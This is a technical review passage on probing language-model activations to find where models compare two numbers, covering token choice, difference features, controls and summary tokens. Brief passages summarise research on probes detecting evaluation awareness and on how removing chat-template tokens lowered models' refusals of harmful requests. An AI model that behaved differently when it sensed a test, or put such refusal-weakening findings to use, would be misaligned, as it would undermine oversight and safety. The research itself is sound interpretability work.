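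Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated choosing an option from producing its letter in multiple-choice questions. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions with four options, labelled A to D. Each option ended with a line break, and the prompt ended with "Answer: (", so the next token was the letter. They trained four-way probes to identify the right option from the activations at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (".

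At the line break, the probes identified the right option in the middle layers, before the model had read "Answer". At the answer tokens, they did poorly until the later layers, where accuracy rose sharply. In the training questions, the first option was always labeled A, so these results could not show whether the probes were reading the position of the right option or its letter.

To test whether the probes were reading the correct option's position or its letter, Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters at random, kept the options in the same order, and scored the original probes against both targets. At the line break, the probes still identified the correct option's position in the middle layers but failed to identify its new letter at any layer. Close to the answer, the late-layer probes identified the new letter but not the position. This suggests that the models first choose an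 option and later look up its letter.

A lettered version of the running example would allow the same test. In all four versions below, 5.7 × 10^2 comes first and 580 second, so b is always the larger number.

| Question | Letters, in order | Position of the right option | Letter to print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is larger? | A, B | Second | B |
| Which is larger? | B, A | Second | A |
| Which is smaller? | A, B | First | A |
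| Which is smaller? | B, A | First | B |

A researcher could train a probe on prompts with the letters in their usual places and test it with the letters swapped. With only two options, a probe that reads the position would score 100% on the position and 0% on the letter, and a probe that reads the letter would do the reverse. Switching between "larger" and "smaller" separates the order from the position in the same way. If comparison questions work like the science questions, the best place to look for the decision would be the final 0 or the question mark in the middle layers, and the best place to look for the symbol would be the last token in late layers.

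The analogy is limited because Wong and colleagues tested two fairly small models with one prompt format and did not use number comparisons. They also sometimes describe the label for their probes as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model chooses. These differ whenever the model is wrong.

Their patching results also suggest that the decision the probe reads at the line break may not directly control the answer. Patching the directions used by the four-way probe had almost no effect at the line break after the last option or at "Answer", but it had a strong effect at the opening bracket, just before the letter.

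A separate set of patches did have an effect at the line breaks. Wong and colleagues trained another probe to classify each option as correct or incorrect, then transferred the activation component along the probe's direction from one prompt to another. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the answer, and 1 means it fully restored the first prompt's answer. The scores were 0.75 to 0.87 in Llama and 0.38 to 0.45 in Qwen when they matched options by letter, but close to zero or negative when they matched options by text.

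Wong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the component is tied to the letter, but there is a simpler explanation. The option with the same text is correct in both prompts, so matching by text replaces one "correct" signal with another and should change nothing. Matching by letter moves the signal to a different option. On this reading, the models use a signal that marks an option as correct, which fits the two-stage account.

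### How the last-token feature fails

A probe may learn a direction that works only for the prompt template it was trained on, and lose accuracy on a new one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on plain statements and tested them on prompts that also asked whether the statement was correct. The probes did not transfer consistently, although those for arithmetic transferred better than those for facts. Probes trained with different wordings of the instruction had similar directions, so adding an instruction mattered more than how it was worded.

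A probe can also learn the format of a prompt instead of the property it is meant to detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes that distinguish test questions from ordinary requests. When the researchers rewrote ordinary requests in the format of a benchmark, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training the probe on test questions and ordinary requests in both formats reduced this error to 7.2%.

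A researcher could train the probe on "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580? A:" and test it on "5.7 × 10^2 or 580, which is larger? Answer:". If accuracy falls to about 50%, the next step is to train a new probe on the second wording. If the new probe succeeds, the activations encode the order of the two numbers, but along a different direction than in the first wording. If it also fails, the order may be missing from that token's activations or may not be linearly readable there.

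If the probe succeeds only in the final layers, it may be reading the answer as the model prepares to print it. Probes at earlier positions can help show whether the model instead made the comparison earlier and moved the result late. If a probe at the final 0 succeeds in the middle layers, the model may have made the comparison there and later moved the result to the colon. If probes fail at every earlier position, the last-token result is weak evidence of a comparison separate from producing the answer.

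Information that arrives this late may also be of little use to the model. Yuchi and colleagues found that probes for the size of numbers in scientific notation worked best near the top of the network, and they suggest that these representations come too late to support the stated answer.

A probe that reads the model's answer will agree with the model even when the model is wrong, but overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a probe also recovers the order 90% of the time. If the probe is reading the model's answer, it will be right on exactly the questions the model gets right. If its errors are unrelated to the model's, it will be about 90% accurate both on the questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. The researcher should therefore score these two groups separately, using the model's answers to the same prompts that produced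 the activations.

In Yuchi and colleagues' study, the probes scored high on pairs that the model answered wrongly, which suggests that they were not just reading the model's printed answer. However, the answers came from prompts with a worked example, while the activations came from prompts without one.

A probe that disagrees with the printed answer can still be reading the model's preference between the options. Suppose a model gives the first number a 40% chance of being the answer when it is larger and a 10% chance when it is smaller. The model always answers with the second number and is right on half of a balanced set. A probe that reads the same preference but uses a cut-off of 25% would identify the larger number every time. Researchers can check for this by ranking the test questions by the probability the model gives to the first number and comparing the resulting AUROC with the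 probe's.

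## Subtracting the states of the two quantities

A probe at the last token of the prompt may be reading the answer that the model is about to give. A researcher can avoid this by reading the two operands instead. Subtracting one operand's state from the other's gives a single vector for the probe, the difference feature:

d = h_a − h_b

In the running example, h_a is the state at the exponent 2 and h_b is the state at the final 0 of 580, both after the same layer.

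The mean difference between two classes has a similar name but is a different calculation. It is the average state over all prompts where a is larger, minus the average state over all prompts where b is larger, at one fixed token. It gives one direction for the whole dataset, like Singhvi's direction from the average "No" state to the average "Yes" state, and a researcher can use it as a probe's weights. The difference feature gives one vector per prompt and requires no labels to compute.

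### A score that reverses when the operands swap

The probe for this feature has no learned constant:

s = w·(h_a − h_b)

The probe predicts that a is larger when s = w·(h_a − h_b) is positive. If the two states are swapped, the score becomes w·(h_b − h_a) = −s, so the prediction reverses. With a constant b₀, the two scores would be s + b₀ and −s + b₀. When |s| < |b₀|, these have the same sign, so the probe predicts that the quantity in the same position is larger both times.

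Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used the same score to rank candidate answers to a question. Looped models run the same layers several times for each token, and Kirin averaged the states over tokens to get the probe's features. An earlier scorer for the same model had learned to prefer whichever candidate came first, which a score without a constant cannot do. At layer 8 on the third pass, the probe's top choice was among the best answers in 63% of groups, compared with 28% by chance. However, probes trained on shuffled labels also beat chance, scoring between 33% and 42%, and Kirin did not find out why.

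Comparison questions add a complication, because swapping two numbers in a prompt does more than swap two vectors. Each state may also reflect whether its number comes first or second. Suppose that h_a = g(a) + p₁ and h_b = g(b) + p₂, where g depends on the number and p₁ and p₂ on the position. The score is then

s = w·[g(a) − g(b)] + w·(p₁ − p₂)

The last term is the same for every prompt, so it acts as a constant term even though the formula doesn't include one. If the training set contains every pair in both orders, the average of d is exactly p₁ − p₂, and subtracting that average from every d removes the term. Testing on both orders shows whether the probe is still biased toward one position.

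The main alternative is to concatenate the two states and give each its own weights:

s = w₁·h_a + w₂·h_b + b₀

A linear probe on the difference feature is the special case where w₂ = −w₁ and b₀ = 0. For states of 4,096 dimensions, it has 4,096 learned parameters instead of 8,193. It also cannot read the size of one operand while ignoring the size of the other, unless the model encodes the two sizes along different directions.

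The disadvantage is that the probe must use the same weights at both positions. Suppose the model represents the size of a along the unit vector u and the size of b along the unit vector v, and the cosine between u and v is c. To give the two sizes equal weight, the weight vector w must satisfy w·u = w·v = 1, and the shortest such vector has length √(2/(1 + c)). If the noise is independent and equally strong in every direction, the difference probe has √(2/(1 + c)) times as much noise as the concatenated one. The two probes are therefore equally noisy when the directions coincide, but the difference probe has 1.41 times as much noise when they are at right angles. Mean pooling, by contrast, loses the order completely when the directions coincide.

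Subtraction also cancels whatever the two states share, which may include the wording of the question and whether it asks for the larger or the smaller number. That could help a probe work on new wordings, but it makes the feature a poor choice for predicting the required-option label.

### Which token to use for each number

A number's last token is the first whose state can reflect the whole number, but the model may not combine the number's tokens there. Evidence that models do this comes mainly from words and names. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single state in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes could no longer reliably identify the current token or the ones before it after the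 first few layers. The same happened at the ends of multi-token words, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues interpret this as a side effect of the model replacing separate pieces with one representation of the whole.

They note that a model may sometimes recognise a name before reading all of it, as when "The Eiff" is enough to suggest the Eiffel Tower. It cannot do the same with a number, because 58 gives no indication that a 0 will follow.

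Numbers also differ from names in that the model still needs their parts. In addition problems, Zhu and colleagues could read a number's full value from the state at its last digit, but patching showed that Mistral-7B used the digits separately instead of taking the whole number from that state. They asked for the sum of 5678 and 1234 and patched in states from a run where the first number was 9999. Replacing the state at the 8 after layer 8 changed the answer from 6912 to 6913, as if the first number were 5679. Replacing the state at the 5 changed the answer to 10912, as if the first number were 9678.

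For comparison questions, the last token is the best default because the evidence for it is stronger. By patching at the last digit of a, Hindupur and colleagues showed that at least one model uses the size it stores there. If a quantity has a unit, as in 110 cm, the token to read is the end of the unit, because the state at the last digit of 110 is the same whether the unit is centimetres or metres.

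### How accurately a probe can read the sizes

The difference feature can order two numbers only if a probe can read their sizes accurately enough. For mixed notation, the best evidence comes from the size probes that Yuchi and colleagues trained on Mistral-7B, which had a median relative error of about 2.3% on synthetic questions. On numbers in scientific papers, the median error was 19.06% and the regression explained only about half the variance (R² = 0.51). The researchers suggest that numbers play many roles in papers, and that the model may represent them along different directions.

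The probes transfer poorly between notations, with an R² of 0.56 at best. The synthetic numbers have 2 to 9 digits, so if they are spread evenly within each length, their log2 values have a standard deviation of about 7.7. An R² of 0.56 then means a typical error of at least 5 on the log2 scale, so the probe's estimate is typically off by a factor of more than 30. A difference probe for mixed notation therefore has to train on both notations, because its weights must work for whichever notation each operand uses.

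A median error can be converted into an expected accuracy for comparisons. Suppose the probe reads log2(a) and log2(b) with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have standard deviation s. The error in the difference between the two readings has standard deviation √2·s. The comparison is right unless this error is larger than the true difference and in the opposite direction, so

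P(correct) = Φ(|log2(a/b)| / (√2·s))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For normal errors, the median absolute error is 0.6745 times s. The calculation for 570 and 580 is:

1. A relative error of 2.3% is log2(1.023) = 0.0328 on the log2 scale.
2. The standard deviation s is 0.0328/0.6745 = 0.0486, and √2·s is 0.0688.
3. The absolute log-ratio of 570 and 580 is 0.0251.
4. Φ(0.0251/0.0688) = Φ(0.365) = 0.64.

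The probe should therefore order this pair correctly about 64% of the time. The formula gives 99.8% for pairs with an absolute log-ratio of 0.2, and an average of about 86% for absolute log-ratios from 0 to 0.2. But in Yuchi and colleagues' tests, such comparisons were no better than chance below 0.2, much worse than the formula predicts from the median error.

Correlated errors can't explain the gap. Even in the worst case, where the errors always have equal size and opposite sign, accuracy at an absolute log-ratio of 0.2 would be 98%.

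Part of the explanation may be that the two results come from different tests. The 2.3% is for Mistral-7B's best layer on whole numbers, while the comparison results cover seven models on numbers with decimals. Yuchi and colleagues treat the two datasets as interchangeable, but the other models' probes may be less accurate than Mistral-7B's.

Another possibility is that the median hides large errors in one notation, because it combines readings from both. For example, errors with a standard deviation of 0.0175 in one notation and 0.43 in the other would give a combined median of 2.3%. They would also be consistent with the reported R² of over 0.998, because the numbers cover such a wide range. The median would be low because half of the readings are accurate, but every comparison would involve a less accurate reading, because every pair contains one number in each notation. The table shows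 the accuracy the formula predicts for the two reported medians and for this case, where √(s₁² + s₂²) replaces √2·s.

| Absolute log-ratio | Median error 2.3%, equal in both notations | Median error 2.3%, nearly all in one notation | Median error 19.06%, equal in both notations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (570 and 580) | 64% | 52% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 59% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 68% | 65% |
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 97% |

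The two right-hand columns are much closer to the observed pattern, although they still predict slightly better-than-chance accuracy for close pairs. A systematic offset between notations could explain the remaining difference. If the probe's estimates are slightly too high for every number in scientific notation, it will always pick that number when a pair is close. It would then be right half the time, since Yuchi and colleagues chose at random which number to convert. These explanations are hypothetical, but reporting the error separately for each notation would test them.

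A difference probe trained on the order label should do better than two separate regressions, because its training penalises errors in the comparison. But it uses the same states, so the comparison will be unreliable if one notation is poorly encoded.

### What digit-by-digit encoding means for the probe

The formula assumes that a number's size lies along one direction. But models also store individual digits, as Levy and Geva (2025) showed in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time and with no question, and read the state at the last token. For each digit t, they trained a probe to predict a point on a circle:

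[cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)]

On new numbers, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. When the researchers instead used probes that placed all 2,000 numbers around a single circle, the probes recovered the exact number at most about 1% of the time. The digit probes worked in both models even though their tokenisers split numbers differently.

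A linear probe can't read the size of a digit well from a circle. Any weighted sum of the cosine and sine is a wave that rises over half the circle and falls over the other half, while the probe's output should rise all the way from 0 to 9. The best-fitting wave explains about 63% of the variance in the digit and ranks 0 above 2. If a model stored numbers only as circles, a linear probe would read even the hundreds digit of 580 with a typical error of 1.7. Yuchi and colleagues' regressions are much more accurate, so the states must contain something else that tracks size. Levy and Geva say they haven't shown that the circles are the only representation.

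*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) gives evidence of this. It measured how much the states for each pair of numbers differ, and found that size on a log scale explained 55% to 63% of the variance in these differences, while the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. This suggests that size is the more prominent feature, but it doesn't directly compare size with Levy and Geva's circles, which represent the digits themselves rather than how many there are.

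The limit matters most for close pairs. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to compare numbers below 1,000 that differ in only one digit. It was wrong on 6% of pairs that differ in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If the model relied on a noisy reading of overall size, pairs that differ only in the units should be by far the hardest. For 571 and 574, an error of 2.3% would give an accuracy of 54%. The model must have access to something more precise than such a reading, probably the digits.

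A difference probe could therefore fail on 571 and 574 even though the model has the information needed to compare them. A nonlinear probe could recover the digits from each state and compare them one by one, but the probe would then be doing even more of the comparison itself.

A number's last digit is of little use for comparison, because it determines the order only when all the other digits match. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in a wide range of language models. In models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, linear classifiers could recover the last digit (the remainder after division by 10) almost perfectly, even for numbers of several tokens. A probe with thousands of weights and a small training set might use this digit to memorise particular numbers, which is another reason to test on new ones.

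### The probe makes the comparison

The main objection to the difference feature is that the probe does the subtraction, not the model. The probe can succeed if the model only encodes each number on a similar scale, so its success shows that the model has encoded the size of each operand, but not that the model has computed their order.

Models encode these sizes even when they aren't prompted to make a comparison. Zhu and colleagues prompted models for a sum, and their probes could read both operands from the first layer onwards. Levy and Geva used prompts that contained one number and no question.

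One possible reply is that later layers solve the problem, because by then the model has copied the size of a into the state of b. Hindupur and colleagues' results make it possible to test this. After the copy, h_a contains u·f(a) and h_b contains v1·f1(a) + v2·f2(b), so the score becomes

s = (w·u)·f(a) − (w·v1)·f1(a) − (w·v2)·f2(b)

The score now has two terms for a, but it is still a function of a plus a function of b. The copy changes how much weight a receives without comparing a with b, and the probe can still recover the order through the w learned in training.

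Finding a copy of *a* at a later token is also weak evidence that the model is preparing to compare. In addition prompts, Zhu and colleagues could read the first number from LLaMA-2-7B's activations at every later token. In Mistral-7B, patching the tokens that were not part of a number had almost no effect on the sum, except at the last token of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues describe the values at most of these positions as memorised but not used.

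In the layer after the copy, the model writes the order of the two quantities into the state of b. A difference probe at that layer could read this order, but it could also still subtract the sizes. The table applies this to the two-number task in Hindupur and colleagues' model.

| Layer | Operand information in h_a | Operand information in h_b | What a successful difference probe could be doing |
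|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Size of a | Size of b | Subtracting the sizes |
| 14, after the copy | Size of a | Both sizes | Subtracting the sizes |
| 15 | Size of a | Both sizes and their order | Subtracting the sizes or reading the order |

A researcher can therefore learn more by training three probes at each layer, on h_a, h_b and their difference. With matched partners, the probe on h_a should stay at about 50% accuracy. If the difference probe succeeds while the probe on h_b is still at chance, the order comes from the subtraction. Once the probe on h_b does equally well, it is the better one to report because it is simpler.

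### Controls without a comparison

The most direct control takes the two states from separate prompts. The crossed set already contains both "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580?" and "Which is larger, 580 or 5.7 × 10^2?". The researcher takes each number's state from the prompt where it comes first. Because of the causal mask, neither state can reflect the other number, so the model cannot have compared them, and any success must come from the probe's subtraction. Both numbers follow the same words, so p₁ and p₂ are equal, and swapping the numbers exactly reverses the score.

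The researcher then trains and tests this probe on the same pairs as the ordinary difference probe, at the same layer, and scores each range of log-ratios separately. If the two probes do equally well, the ordinary probe's success is no evidence of a comparison. If the ordinary probe does better, especially on close pairs, the state of b may contain useful information from a. The ordinary probe could also do better because the model encodes the second number more precisely than the first. Training the separate-prompt probe on prompts where each number comes second, after an unrelated number, would help check this.

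A second control keeps both numbers in one prompt but does not ask the model to compare their sizes. Zhu and colleagues' wording would give "Q: What is the sum of 5.7 × 10^2 and 580? A:". "Q: Which is luckier, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580? A:" is closer to the original question because it changes only one word. The researcher trains one difference probe on the original questions and another on the control questions, then tests each probe on both sets.

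If the probe is equally accurate on the control questions, its result does not depend on the model being asked to compare. The probe may be subtracting the sizes, or the model may compare any two numbers it reads. The separate-prompt control distinguishes these possibilities because it also rules out automatic comparisons. If the probe is more accurate on the original questions, the request to compare has changed the states, but perhaps only because the model encoded the sizes more precisely when the question made them relevant.

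Zhu and colleagues did not train order probes, so their study does not include this control. But their size probes were accurate enough that a difference probe on addition prompts should get most pairs right when the numbers are far apart. The result for close pairs is harder to predict because, at every layer, fewer than half of the size probes' readings were within 1% of the true value. So if the difference probe's accuracy differs between comparison and addition prompts, the gap is most likely to appear on close pairs.

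## Reading tokens that summarise what came before

The difference feature combines the states at the two numbers, so the probe, rather than the model, may be making the comparison. A researcher can instead read one later token that has little content of its own, such as the question mark after 580. If the order can be read from the state there, attention must have moved information about both numbers to that token. Summary tokens come in four kinds, which differ in what puts that information there.

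| Kind | Example | What puts information there |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | The question mark after 580 | Ordinary training on text, where gathering earlier content can help to predict later words |
| Chat-template tokens | The markers between the user's question and the model's reply | Training the model to reply after these markers |
| Trained summary tokens | BERT's [CLS] token, gist tokens | An objective or attention mask that makes the output depend on the token |
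| Appended cue text | "The larger number is" | The model's reaction to words that the researcher added |

A search found no experiments that compare these tokens on comparison questions. In the closest evidence, from Hindupur and colleagues, the model compares two numbers at the second number's last token, before the "is" that ends the sentence. Yuchi and colleagues' probes read the order at a punctuation mark, the colon after "A", but that colon was also the last token of the prompt. Most of the evidence on summary tokens therefore comes from other tasks, such as detecting sentiment or harmful requests.

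### What a fixed token can hold

A summary token is usually the same token in every prompt, so it has the same starting vector. Any difference between its states in two prompts must therefore come from attention, the only step that moves information between positions.

In models such as Llama and Qwen, every prompt has the same vector at the question mark at layer 0, so an order probe there must score exactly 50% on a balanced set, which gives the researcher a baseline. GPT-2 is an exception because it adds each token's position to its starting vector, which can reveal how many tokens the numbers take up. A probe at the last digit of b need not score 50% at layer 0, because that digit varies between prompts.

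Reading a fixed token removes differences in the token itself, but attention can still bring in information about the notation, the number of digits or the word "larger". Attention can also bring in the sizes of both numbers without which one is larger, so the probe has to subtract them, as at the last token of b.

The token also holds only what attention has moved there. If a probe fails at the question mark, the state at the final 0 may still encode the order, so the failure is weak evidence that the model did not compare the numbers.

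### Punctuation

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) presented early evidence that activations at punctuation tokens carry meaning from the preceding text, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small models. In one task, a story describes one person who loves parties and another who hates them, and the model predicts whether one of them feels excited or nervous about a gala.

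The researchers patched in information from a story with the opposite feelings and measured how much the score difference between "excited" and "nervous" changed. They held the attention weights fixed so that the model could not shift attention away from the patched tokens. Patching the whole phrases that express the feelings, including their commas, reduced the difference by 75%. Patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as patching only the words before them (38%).

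Tigges and colleagues then tested Pythia-2.8B on one-sentence film reviews, each followed by "Review Sentiment:". They used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from the states of all tokens lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, almost half the full effect. The difference in scores between the two answers fell by 71% when the direction was removed at all tokens, but by only 18%, about a quarter as much, when it was removed only at commas. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

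The request for the sentiment came after the review, so the causal mask prevented the request from affecting the states at the commas. The model had therefore gathered the sentiment before the request appeared. Sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review, but the order of two numbers is often irrelevant to the text that follows, so the model may not gather it in advance.

The model also relied more on punctuation when it was further back in the text. Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each statement of feeling, then divided the effect of patching the full stop by the effect of patching the words before it. This ratio rose from 0.29 with no added text to 1.15 with 22 added tokens. In the running example, the answer starts only a few tokens after the question mark, so the model may rely little on a summary there. Adding irrelevant text before "A:" might make the model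 rely more on the question mark, but it would not change a probe's score there, because the state at the question mark cannot depend on later tokens.

Models differ in how they use punctuation. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set the states of selected tokens to zero and checked whether the model could still answer a question. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, performance stayed high when nearly all tokens except full stops and question marks were zeroed, and fell sharply when only those punctuation tokens were zeroed. In a Gemma model, punctuation alone was enough in layers 12, 15 and 17, but it was not necessary in any of those layers. In a DeepSeek model, it was enough only in the first and last layers. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a question mark summarises the question in a new model.

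Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, found that deleting common function words and commas from the text consistently lowered scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and BABILong-4k, a test of reasoning over long texts. This is weaker evidence than patching provides that these tokens summarise earlier text, because deleting them also makes the text less natural.

To read the question mark, a researcher can find its position in the prompt and then the token that covers it. Some tokenisers join a question mark to a following line break, so the same text should follow the question mark in every prompt. When the relation comes last, as in "5.7 × 10^2 or 580, which is larger?", the comma and the question mark are both useful to read. The comma comes after both numbers but before the relation, so it suits the order label. However, the comma alone does not show that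 b has ended, since the number could have continued as 580,000. The question mark comes after everything, so it can also be used for the required-option label.

### Chat-template tokens

Chat models wrap each question in a template. In Qwen3, five tokens follow the user's text: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. Software that reads the last token of the prompt will read the final line break, perhaps without the researcher noticing.

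In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of correcting this. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 a question followed by an answer with either a short-term or a long-term focus. For example, an organisation could focus on "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or "Culture-building and capability development". They trained a logistic probe at each of the model's 36 layers to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and kept both prompts from each pair in the same data split.

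| Token | Best probe accuracy | Distance between the average states of the two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Final line break of the template | About 93% | 2.62 |
| Last token of the answer text | 99.2% | 30.30 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues go too far in describing the direction they had obtained from the line break as essentially noise, because a probe that reads noise would score about 50%, not 93%. Two classes can still be separable when their averages are close, if the states within each class vary little. The gain in accuracy also reflects a difference of only about seven errors. An 80/20 split of 600 prompts leaves 120 for testing, so 99.2% accuracy means one error and 93% means about eight.

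The label in this experiment describes text that the researchers put in the prompt, not a choice the model made. At the last token of the answer text, the probe already scored about 80% at layer 0, before the model had done much processing. The result supports reading the last content token to find out what a text contains, but it does not show that this token is also the best place to find the model's own decision.

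A second experiment in the same study suggests the opposite. The model chose between a short-term and a long-term investment, with payments and delays that varied across prompts, and the researchers plotted its states at the template tokens. States from prompts that led to different choices overlapped at the marker that ends the user's turn, but had separated cleanly by the time the model reached the word "assistant". Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the model commits to an investment somewhere between these two tokens. But the plots show only the directions along which the states vary most. In the first experiment, plots of this kind showed no separation between answers that a probe could distinguish with 99.2% accuracy. A probe might therefore have detected the choice of investment at an earlier token.

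Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a similar division between what a request contains and how the model responds. They tested chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template. At each position, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then took the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and checked which average each was closer to:

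s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

At the last instruction token, the exceptions mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the last template token they mostly grouped by whether the model refused.

The template tokens also affected whether the models refused. When Zhao and colleagues removed them, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

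They also tested whether the two positions give different directions. They gave the model a harmless request, followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm, to which the model should answer "No". Shifting the states along the direction from the instruction token changed the answer to "Certainly", but shifting them along the direction from the template token generally left it at "No", as expected if the template token's direction represents refusal rather than harm.

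The same design would suit comparison questions. A researcher could compute two average states from "larger" questions that the model answers correctly, one for questions where a is larger and one for questions where b is, and then test them on questions the model gets wrong. If the states for the wrongly answered questions group by the true order at the question mark and by the model's answer at the last template token, the question mark is the better place to look for the comparison. The test needs wrong answers of both kinds, and a model that almost always names the second number will rarely name the first by mistake.

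### Tokens trained to summarise

BERT, an older type of language model, has a special token called [CLS] at the start of its input. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so this token's state can include information from the whole text, and training makes that state useful for classification. In a decoder-only model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its state is the same whichever numbers follow. In PoolBench, probes on the first token did no better than guessing.

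The first token can still look important. *What Layers When* (2025), a study of models that learn to skip some of their computation, found that start-of-text tokens and punctuation had very high importance scores in all layers. It notes that a start token cannot have gathered information from the sentence, and suggests that models use this token to dilute attention, giving it weight that would otherwise mix in information from other tokens. High attention to a token is therefore not evidence that the token holds a summary.

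A decoder can learn to use a summary token if the token comes after the text. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) adds a gist token to the vocabulary and changes the attention mask during fine-tuning so that later tokens can attend to the gist token but not to the prompt before it. In the running example, a researcher would put the gist token between the question mark and "A:". The colon could then receive information about the numbers only through the gist token.

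If the fine-tuned model answers reliably, the gist token's states must contain enough to determine the answer. They might contain the order of the two sizes, or equally the sizes themselves, which the model then compares at the colon. The mask forces the information through the gist token but doesn't guarantee that the comparison happens there.

*Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (2025) places gist tokens at the end of every sentence. Each one can attend to its own sentence and to earlier gist tokens, and the only training objective is to predict the next token. If two sentences each contained one number, the gist tokens after the second sentence would be the first that could store which number is larger. But training would reward storing this only when it helps to predict later text.

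Both methods fine-tune the model, so a probe on a gist token shows what the fine-tuned model has learned to store. The original model may process the same question differently.

### Cue text added by the researcher

A researcher can also create a summary token by adding a cue after the question, such as "The larger number is", and reading the state at one of its tokens. The cue can lead the model to represent the numbers' order at a known position. But it can also cause the model to work out that order, so the probe may detect a comparison that the cue caused. This risk is greatest when the original text only mentions the two numbers, because the cue is then the only request for a comparison.

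Models can make comparisons at the end of an unfinished sentence. GPT-2 small did so in Hanna and colleagues' sentences about wars, where it could not have made the comparison earlier. When the prompt contains two complete numbers, the model could compare them before the cue or at it.

To find out whether the order was present before the cue, a researcher would:

1. Train order probes at every token from the end of b to the question mark, using prompts without the cue.
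2. Add the cue after the question mark, run the prompts again and compare the states at those same tokens.
3. Train probes at the cue tokens on the same pairs of numbers, and compare their scores with the earlier ones.

The second step only tests the code, so the informative comparison is the one in the third step. Because of the causal mask, adding a cue later in the prompt cannot change the earlier states, apart from tiny rounding differences. If they change by more than that, the tokeniser may have joined the question mark to the start of the cue, or the software may have put the cue in the wrong place.

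| Order probes before the cue | Order probe at the cue | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds | Succeeds | The order was already readable, so the cue did not create it |
| At least one succeeds | Near chance | The order was readable earlier but is not linearly readable at the cue; the earlier token is the one to use |
| All near chance | Succeeds | The cue may have caused the comparison, or made an order that was hard to read earlier easier to read |
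| All near chance | Near chance | The probes found no evidence of the order at any of these tokens |

"Readable" does not mean that the model made the comparison. The cue token may only contain information about both sizes, especially in the third row.

A control cue unrelated to size, such as "The luckier number is", can narrow down the explanations for the third result. If a new probe reads the order equally well after this cue, the order's readability did not depend on the word "larger". If the order is readable only after "The larger number is", the request for the larger number probably made it readable. In that case, the probe shows what the model can compute when prompted again, not what it had already computed from the question.

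A cue that names the relation also spoils the test of whether the model registered "larger" or "smaller" in the question. Suppose the question is "Which is smaller, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580?" and the model ignores the adjective. Adding "The smaller number is" repeats the relation, so a probe for the required option could succeed because of the cue. "The answer is" avoids this problem because it is the same for both kinds of question.

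The choice of token within the cue also matters. In "The larger number is", the model is about to produce a number at "is", so the state there may reflect the upcoming answer, as at the colon in the running example. The word "number" is a better place to read because it comes after the request but one token before the model has to answer.

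## Reading the model's own answer and written reasoning

The features described so far are taken from the question, before the model answers. Once the model generates text, its later states can also reflect that text. If it answers the running example with "580 is larger.", the state at the full stop can draw on both numbers, any comparison the model made and the printed answer. A probe for the order could succeed there just by detecting "580" in the answer. However, only tokens from the answer onwards can show whether the states represent that particular answer as right or wrong. Tokens within written reasoning can show when the model settles on an answer.

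### Finding positions in a response

To collect the states, a researcher can save the generated tokens and run the prompt and response through the model again in one pass. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this combined input to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Because of the causal mask, the second pass gives the same states as generation, apart from rounding. The second pass should use the saved tokens because converting the printed text back into tokens can split it differently.

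| Position | What its state can reflect | How to locate it |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The question, and the answer the model is preparing | Count the prompt's tokens |
| First generated token | Also the first piece of the response | Take the next token |
| Token before the exact answer | Everything up to the answer, but not the answer's text | Step back one token from the start of the answer |
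| Last exact-answer token | The whole answer | Search the response for the two options, or have another model extract the answer |
| End of the first sentence | The first sentence, which often contains the answer | Find the first full stop that is not part of a number or abbreviation |
| End of the reasoning | All of the written reasoning | Find the marker that closes the reasoning, or a fixed phrase that introduces the answer |
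| End of the response | Everything | Take the last token before the end-of-text marker |

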